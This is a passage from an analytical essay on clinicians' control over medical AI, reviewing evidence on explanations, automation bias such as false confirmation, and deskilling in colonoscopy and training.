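The best reply is that clinicians are in a much stronger position than loan applicants because they have training and can examine the same evidence. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that an explanation can improve a user's working understanding of a system even if it does not reproduce how the system reached its output. If a program attributes pneumonia to a shadow at the base of the right lung, a radiologist can check whether the shadow is there. Defenders can add that the fault lies with managers or courts who treat having an explanation as proof of control. Removing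 the explanation would leave the clinician with the same blame and less information. Lima and colleagues themselves consider explanations an important part of responsible use. They want designers to prefer models that people can understand directly, to test explanations on their intended users, and to have legal duties that they cannot pass on.

The reply shows that clinicians can sometimes use an explanation to check an answer. Lima and colleagues' worry has more force in the experiments, which concern how often clinicians manage it. The clinicians who saw the biased models could examine the X-rays and laboratory results themselves, yet the 226 professionals who had the explanations did much worse, on average, than they would have done unaided. A failure that common is better evidence against the heat maps than against the clinicians. It would be harsh to call them careless, even if they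 met tracing's condition, which is only that a person be "in a position to understand" the system.

### What would count towards tracing

An explanation counts towards tracing if it helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong, so that they reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting correspondingly more of the right ones. To test this, a developer or hospital would have to show the explanations to the kind of clinician who will use them, on cases that include the model's real mistakes.

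The explanation also has to reveal the type of error that matters. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* tested explanations on radiologists who judge from scans how far a cancer has spread. One format helped them check individual spots on the scan but not how the system assigned a stage. A more abstract format exposed errors in the overall decision, though radiologists found it hard to interpret. A hospital using the first format could reasonably expect its radiologists to notice a false spot, but not a mistaken rule for combining the spots into a stage.

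Clinicians can catch some errors only if the explanation faithfully describes the model. A radiologist cannot learn from a heat map that a model relies on bone density, for example, unless the map shows what the model used. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that many explanations reflect what stands out in an image rather than what is informative for the task. A heat map that highlights the lungs may therefore be weak evidence that the model relied on them. Durán and Jongsma raised the same doubt about heat maps, and participants in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) complained that they had no information about how reliable the explanations or predictions were.

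Explanations can also help only if clinicians read them, and professionals in one triage simulation skipped them. Asking staff whether they find explanations useful is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, participants who found the explanations helpful did tend to improve. But in Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists rated the three kinds of advice about equally helpful, even though those given the ranked list agreed with wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the others.

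## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Spitzer and colleagues counted how often radiologists agreed with a model's wrong diagnoses, but such counts do not show how many of the mistakes the advice caused. If a radiologist would have mistaken an abscess for a tumour anyway, and the model makes the same mistake, the radiologist is counted as agreeing with wrong advice even though it did not change the diagnosis. To measure the advice's influence, researchers need to know what clinicians would have decided without it.

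### Commission, omission and false confirmation

Automation research, which began in aviation, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on wrong output. For example, a program marks a harmless shadow on a mammogram as cancer, and a radiologist who had seen nothing suspicious calls the woman back for a biopsy. An error of omission occurs when a radiologist misses a real cancer because they relied on the program and it did not mark the cancer.

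False confirmation, in which wrong advice reinforces a clinician's own mistake, is harder to notice. For example, a radiologist may mistake a cancer for a harmless cyst, and the program may also label it benign. The radiologist then has no particular reason to look again, and anyone who later checks the records will see that the two agreed.

### How researchers measure them

The most direct method is to compare readings made with wrong advice to readings of the same cases made without advice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, included eight films without the disease that the AI wrongly reported as abnormal. Radiologists called these films abnormal 51.4% of the time without AI and 86.0% of the time when they saw the AI's result, so the wrong advice accounts for about 35 percentage points of the 86.0%.

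A good program seldom makes mistakes, so researchers usually add errors deliberately. Clinicians will probably catch more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with 200 mammograms in which researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category to make the errors plausible but not obvious.

Researchers can also ask clinicians for a diagnosis, show them the AI's advice, ask again, and count how often they switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose an AI is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. A doctor working alone diagnoses 60 of those 100 correctly, but switches to a wrong diagnosis for 30 of those 60 after seeing the AI's advice. Those 30 are 3% of all patients, 30% of the patients for whom the advice was wrong, and 50% of the patients for whom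 wrong advice contradicted a right diagnosis. Published estimates use all three denominators.

Researchers can detect false confirmation only if they record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's answer. If the clinician sees the image and the answer together, researchers can't tell a false confirmation from an error of commission.

### Mammograms

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from nothing suspicious to probable cancer and guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. All ten suggestions in an initial training set were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

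| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a breast look more suspicious than it was, which could lead to needless tests in a clinic. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Thomas Dratsch said he had expected the less experienced radiologists to be vulnerable but was surprised by the effect on experts.

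These very large effects come from comparing wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so they don't measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 30 points. The study's conditions were also unusually likely to produce misplaced trust, because the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before any wrong ones.

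In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) appraises this experiment among others and concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair about the size of the effect, but it is harder to doubt that an effect exists, because experiments with an unaided comparison also find one.

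In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on the same 20 scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, so the false marks apparently made no difference to them. The groups in this study, like Dratsch and colleagues' group of five experts, were too small to establish how much protection experience gives.

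Omission errors have had less attention, although a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers fixated on the image less and looked at it for a shorter time in these cases. So the AI's advice affected how closely they examined the image, as well as how they judged what they saw.

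### Advice from language models

Image-reading programs produce a label or a mark, but a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in AI would follow such advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

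Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given a flawed version of it. Those given unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, participants were free to ignore the model, and about 70% in both groups consulted it.

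The averages understate the loss of accuracy in the cases with errors, because they include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, accuracy there was about 62%, nearly 30 points lower than in the group with unaltered advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

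*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

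When doctors could see the assistant's main suggestion, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). When doctors could not see the suggestion, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40%). Most of the apparent deference in this trial was therefore the doctor and the assistant reaching the same wrong diagnosis. After statistical adjustment, doctors who saw the wrong suggestion matched it 17 percentage points more often, but this difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from 3 points less often to 37 points more often.

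The assistant's only input was the conversation, which is a likely reason for the shared mistakes. If the doctor never asked about a recent journey, the assistant had no information about it either. The cases were also deliberately hard. One of the researchers worked for the product's manufacturer, but the assessors who marked the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used AI. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations when they saw its suggestions, compared with 65% without it.

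### Pathology and time pressure

Planted errors may be unlike the mistakes that real software makes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) instead used a working model that made its own mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the model's estimates in view. They had limited time for half of the images.

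The percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because a genetic test on a tumour needs enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% minimum that one common method requires, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. They counted automation bias when a pathologist's estimate was correct without AI but incorrect when a wrong AI estimate was shown. Suppose 20% of the cells are tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 22% alone, then settles on 30% after seeing the model's estimate of 40%. The laboratory would then run a test that might miss a mutation because the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

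Pathologists abandoned a correct initial estimate for wrong AI advice in about 7% of all the estimates they made with AI, which is close to the 6% to 11% in earlier studies of other specialties. Because those estimates include many in which the model was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with, the 7% does not mean that pathologists rejected 93% of the wrong advice.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the advice, using a standard ratio called the weight of advice. It divides the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

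weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the example, the pathologist moved 8 points out of a possible 18, which gives a weight of 0.44, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Across the experiment, the model's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own. This may be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, and AI did make the pathologists more accurate overall.

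Time pressure made errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent, and pathologists relied more on the model when they had to hurry. Pathologists who were more experienced, or who had been confident in their unaided estimates, relied on it less. Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had relied on it more. A hospital that asks clinicians how confident they are in an AI-assisted reading may therefore be measuring how much they trust the software.

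### False confirmation

The business researcher Rikard Rosenbacke argues that most studies overlook false confirmation because they focus on doctors who reject good advice. For the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with AI, then with AI and an explanation. They made 330 diagnoses, and false confirmation accounted for more than two-thirds of the errors.

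The physicians also described their thinking aloud. *Heuristics and Errors in XAI-Augmented Clinical Decision-Making* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reports that they stopped looking for other information when the AI agreed with a mistaken diagnosis. Those who felt unsure sometimes switched to a wrong diagnosis the AI had suggested.

A larger set of figures comes from an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed images as melanoma or harmless mole, first alone and at least two weeks later with AI that explained its answers. After Rosenbacke and colleagues reanalysed the data, the German team that ran the experiment responded with a full count for 109 clinicians in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024).

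| Clinician's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Number of diagnoses | Clinician changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 (55%) |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 (13%) |

Clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis 44% of the time when wrong AI advice contradicted it. They also abandoned 7% of the correct diagnoses that the AI supported, so people change their minds between sessions for other reasons. The 37-percentage-point difference is a rough measure of the wrong advice's influence, though the cases the AI got wrong were probably harder. Rosbach and colleagues' method of calculation would give a rate of 4% (64 of 1,508 diagnoses).

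The last row shows false confirmation, with clinicians keeping 131 of 150 wrong diagnoses. The AI did not cause these errors, since clinicians had already made them on their own, and many would have remained without it. But the patients lost a chance of correction. When the AI was right and the clinician wrong, clinicians corrected 199 of 359 diagnoses, so correct advice might have led them to fix many of the 131.

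The table also shows that clinicians and the AI tended to misjudge the same moles. Clinicians working alone correctly assessed 70% of the moles that the AI got right, but only 49% of those it got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 100 times rather than 150.

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, a doctor consults a second doctor only when the AI contradicts the diagnosis. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, object that the rule ignores false confirmation, where the AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis. In the melanoma data, the rule would have sent 505 of the 1,508 diagnoses to a second doctor, including 359 of the 509 that clinicians first got wrong. But in the 1,003 cases where AI and clinician agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time, and none of these cases would have gone to a second doctor. A hospital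 could find some of these errors by also sending a random sample of agreed cases for a second opinion.

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that doctors reach a decision before they consult the AI. That should reduce errors of commission, because doctors will have a considered view to defend. It seems unlikely to prevent false confirmation, which begins with the doctor's own wrong decision. Physicians in their study also sometimes kept their first diagnosis when the AI was right, and committing to an answer early could make that worse.

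### Evidence that clinicians resist

Some clinicians resist wrong AI advice mostly because they rarely follow AI advice at all. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an online experiment with 223 dermatologists. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct diagnosis, the dermatologists kept their own in 487 of 569 cases (86%). But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

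A smaller study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), found the opposite pattern. Its participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. Dermatologists judging skin images were working in their own specialty, whereas the nurses were given short written cases from primary care.

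The largest piece of contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial in real clinics, reported by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before their appointments, some patients talked to a chatbot, which took their history and sent the specialist a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the specialists' notes about these patients from notes about patients who had not used the chatbot. The notes also showed no significant difference in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written.

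The study is good evidence that specialists did not copy the chatbot's report wholesale. It is weaker evidence about whether they deferred to its mistakes, since the researchers planted no errors and did not report what specialists did when the chatbot was wrong. If a chatbot usually reaches the diagnosis that a specialist would have reached, a deferential specialist's notes will look like other specialists' notes. The report's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in two-thirds of the cases compared and conflicted with it in fewer than 6%. In most of the rest, the specialist had written no diagnosis. The specialists may have judged each case for themselves and usually agreed with the report, or they may have accepted what they read. On average they spent 15 seconds on the report and about three minutes with the patient.

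### Why the estimates differ

The experiments' results differ partly because their AI systems are wrong at such different rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of suggestions wrong after the training set, and Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong for one group. A hospital would not knowingly buy a tool that was wrong so often. High error rates could make deference look rarer than it is, because clinicians who notice mistakes become suspicious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports studies in which trust collapsed after people saw a system make errors, even when it was performing as expected. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns in a briefing that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong, and so miss the few errors it makes.

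Suppose an AI is wrong about 200 of 10,000 patients a year. If clinicians follow the wrong advice half the time, 100 patients get a wrong result. If clinicians have become less attentive because the AI is usually right, and follow its wrong advice 90% of the time, 180 patients do. Both numbers are far smaller than a laboratory error rate of 30% would suggest, but in the second case clinicians catch only 20 of the AI's 200 errors.

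Clinicians in laboratory studies also lack some of their usual ways of catching mistakes. Cusacovich and colleagues told doctors not to consult outside sources, and a doctor judging a written case cannot examine the patient or wait a day. On the other hand, people in an experiment may try harder than they would at the end of a shift. The chest X-ray pilot suggests that record-keeping can matter too. Radiologists agreed with false alarms slightly more often when the AI's result would stay on file than when the system would delete it (86.0% against 80.5%), perhaps because they expected to have to explain a disagreement later.

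Experience usually protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, though how much varies widely. In the melanoma data, 15 clinicians had scored better than the AI when working unaided, and their errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 with its help. Some of that increase is probably chance, because people selected for an unusually good first score tend to score lower the next time. But excellent readers also have more correct answers that could become wrong and fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

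The effort of checking is another likely cause. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. A doctor can check a claimed drug interaction in a minute. Checking an estimate that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells means counting them, which is too slow for routine work. Time pressure also increases reliance, because each check takes up a larger share of the time available.

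Finally, some measurements of over-reliance do not record a decision. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to rank answers from three language models and counted over-reliance whenever a wrong answer was ranked first. A physician who thought all three answers were poor still had to rank one first.

### Reasonable trust or a missing clinician

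A clinician who follows wrong advice has not necessarily lost control. Deferring to a more accurate program is reasonable, even when it leads to an error, if the clinician knows the program's record with similar patients and has looked for signs that this is a case it handles badly.

Clinicians often don't know how reliable an AI is. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), physicians asked to judge an AI's accuracy overestimated it by about 30%. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had only ten mammograms on which to judge the AI, all with correct suggestions. Their trust was understandable, but it did not rest on real evidence of reliability, and a salesperson's demonstration could give hospital staff the same impression.

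A stricter test is whether clinicians respond differently to right and wrong advice. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians whom the AI contradicted changed their diagnosis in 55% of cases when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong, a modest difference. The dermatologists switched in 10% of cases when the AI was right and 14% when it was wrong. In the simulated consultations, seeing the assistant's suggestion raised agreement with wrong suggestions by 17 points. If the suggestion was right in all the other consultations, seeing it raised agreement with right ones by 18 points.

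A clinician who moves towards good and bad advice equally readily does not detect the software's errors, but may still improve on the software because their own first opinion contains information. Control in the sense of tracking requires the combined system of clinician and software to respond to the facts about the patient. The clinician contributes to that by noticing something the software missed, and can hardly do so without examining the patient or the image.

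*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why trainee radiologists revised mammogram ratings after seeing AI output. Some had overlooked a finding and saw it once the AI pointed it out, while about as many trusted the AI more than themselves. These revisions can look identical, but a trainee who looked again and saw a lump would probably have kept the original rating if there had been no lump, whereas one who only trusted the AI would have changed it either way.

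When that second attitude becomes routine, the clinician no longer affects the outcome. The eye-tracking experiment suggests how this can happen without anyone choosing it, since readers looked less at images in which the AI had missed a cancer. A reader who has stopped looking altogether may not know that the outcome now depends on the software alone.

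## Does relying on AI weaken clinicians' skill and role?

Clinicians who have stopped looking at images can start again if they still know how to read them, but years of relying on AI might erode that skill. A radiologist who can no longer tell a cyst from a cancer unaided may still know the software's error rate, but will struggle to spot which scans it got wrong.

Deskilling means losing unaided ability through reliance on a tool, so it can only happen to someone who had the ability, such as a consultant who read scans alone for twenty years before AI arrived. A trainee who has read every scan with AI may never acquire the skill, and is less likely than the consultant to notice that it is missing. Researchers can test the consultant before and after AI arrives, but they can only compare the trainee with others who learned without it.

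### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI systems analyse the video in real time and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

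Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The centres belonged to a randomised trial in which the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

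Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. It persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

If AI caused the fall in detection, about one patient in 17 went home from an AI-free examination with no adenoma found when the same doctors would have found one a few months earlier. The doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, but these numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

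### What else changed in those months

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025) that fatigue or haste alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to test this.

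The patients also differed. The second group was slightly younger, which should lower detection, but included more men and more people under sedation, which should raise it. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The two centres with the highest initial detection rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, had the largest falls, of 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months is partly luck and the next three tend to be more ordinary. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at the two centres that started low, and those fell too, from 21.7% to 20.9% and from 22.9% to 19.0%. It can therefore explain why some centres fell further than others, but it does not easily explain why all four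 fell.

Even with AI, doctors' adenoma detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without it but lower than the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas and AI helped doctors find more of those present. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI helped doctors little when it was on and made them worse when it was off. If they are right, many randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted performance it had already lowered. Researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by also following endoscopists who never used AI over the same six months.

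Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose an ability in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, and cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed, but a hospital can probably restore attention faster than it can retrain someone who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like.

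Sánchez considers the finding a signal that other researchers should test. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed in their reply to letters about the study, calling it "hypothesis-generating".

### Does the effect last?

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial with a different design, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in a fixed order, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

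| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but this retained gain nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with no change, but also with a fall of about five points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

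Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary effect would also fit a lapse of attention, because a doctor who expects the AI back tomorrow has less reason to look hard today. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. If so, they could not have lost skill through relying on it.

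The longest study is also the most reassuring, as it found no decline in unaided detection over three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at a single centre and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, while the others stayed about the same. However, the research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

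The patient matching is also a concern. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Okumura group concede that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7% of those they examined with it. They think unmeasured differences between the patients are the likely cause, because the cancers averaged 20 millimetres across and doctors should rarely need AI to see a cancer that size. That is plausible, but if the patients examined without AI were at higher risk of cancer, they may also have had more adenomas to find, which could have hidden a decline in skill.

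These studies do not establish whether experienced endoscopists permanently lose skill. The Polish result is better evidence that doctors do worse when a tool they are used to is unavailable, but confirming even that would require a trial with a proper control group.

### Learning with AI from the start

In randomised trials, trainees generally perform better with AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools such trials. In one, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, six trainees worked in pairs with experts on the same patients, which showed what the trainees had overlooked. They missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without. These results don't show how well trainees perform once the AI is switched off.

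Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then performed independently, without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile polyps, which are flatter and easier to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, and Orzeszko and colleagues think frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully.

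The comparison includes 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a five-percentage-point gap between two groups of three could easily be due to which doctors were in each group.

The result counts against the assumption that learning with AI must leave people less able. But a trainee using a polyp detector still steers the camera, cleans the bowel wall and looks behind its folds, and can learn from the detector's marks what a faint polyp looks like. A program that returns a finished diagnosis offers less practice. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), clinicians discussing software for reading heart tracings feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" if it just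 produced diagnoses, though some thought software that highlighted the relevant part of the tracing could be useful for teaching.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) gives the example of a resident, a surgeon in training, planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint. Normally the resident studies the images, proposes a plan and defends it to a senior surgeon. If software supplies the classification, the plan and the likely outcome, the resident may become good at checking plans without ever learning to make one. The resident has only the software's plan to go on, without the years of earlier cases that an experienced surgeon can test it against.

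An experiment outside medicine supports this worry. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the ability a supervisor of AI needs most. However, one short task is very different from years of medical training, and the assistant was there to get the task done, whereas an AI tutor comments on the learner's own attempts. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* (2026), which combines 12 randomised trials of simulated clinical training, found AI-assisted teaching better than traditional teaching for surgical and other invasive procedures, but found no significant difference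 for assessment and diagnosis.

There is less evidence on trainees than on experts, but the trainees' position is more worrying. Experts who have grown lazy can practise to regain their skill, but trainees who never learned to read the image would have to start from the beginning, and in time there may be fewer colleagues able to teach them.

### What the Ghent physicians wanted to keep

Clinicians need both skill and a role in which to use it if they are to have control. For *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital, from trainees to senior staff. The physicians thought aloud while sorting 30 statements about what a hypothetical decision support system might do in four clinical situations. Few of them had much experience with such tools.

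Most of the physicians were glad to hand over administration, and many were willing to delegate other tasks too, as long as the physician kept final responsibility and made every important decision. Some wanted this control simply because they like to be in charge. One said, "I always want to do what I want." Others thought a physician must know what is going on, and would follow the system's advice if it came with a good enough explanation. Still others cited their professional autonomy. Not all of them wanted an unlimited right to overrule the system. One thought it would be good to block certain actions by colleagues who are "cowboys".

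Tracking and tracing require more than a right to overrule. A physician who has that right but never finds grounds to use it does not make the decision respond to anyone's reasons. The Ghent physicians readily accepted responsibility, but only those who wanted to know what was going on were also asking for the understanding that tracing requires. A physician also keeps the right to overrule after losing the skill to use it well, just as the Polish endoscopists kept their authority when they were finding fewer adenomas.

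The study's title comes from a better argument for the physician's role. One physician said that the AI shows only one road to Rome, while "both me and my patient benefit from the road that I know best." If two operations are about equally good on average, the better one for this patient may be the one this surgeon has performed 300 times. That experience is a valid reason to choose the operation, but software that does not know the surgeon's record cannot take it into account. The argument holds only while surgeons have skills of their own.

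### Pellegrino's argument

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk and colleagues) bases its account of the clinician's role on the work of the bioethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma. Illness takes away some of a person's freedom and independence, and the patient has to ask for help from someone who knows more. The clinician responds with what Pellegrino called the act of profession, a public promise to use medical knowledge for the patient's good. Because the duties of medicine follow from this encounter, Pellegrino and Thomasma speak of medicine's internal morality.

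On this account, a clinician has to work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Diagnostic instruments have long helped with the first of these questions, and AI now helps with the second by setting out treatment options. The last requires *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which here means combining the evidence with the patient's values and circumstances. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that AI cannot take this over, because it cannot bear responsibility for applying knowledge to a particular person, for responding to someone who is suffering, or for judging wisely what to do. They conclude that medicine should use AI only under meaningful human control, and set five requirements:

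- primacy of clinical judgement
- prohibition of forced automation
- traceability and explainability
- transparency towards patients
- retaining clinical authority

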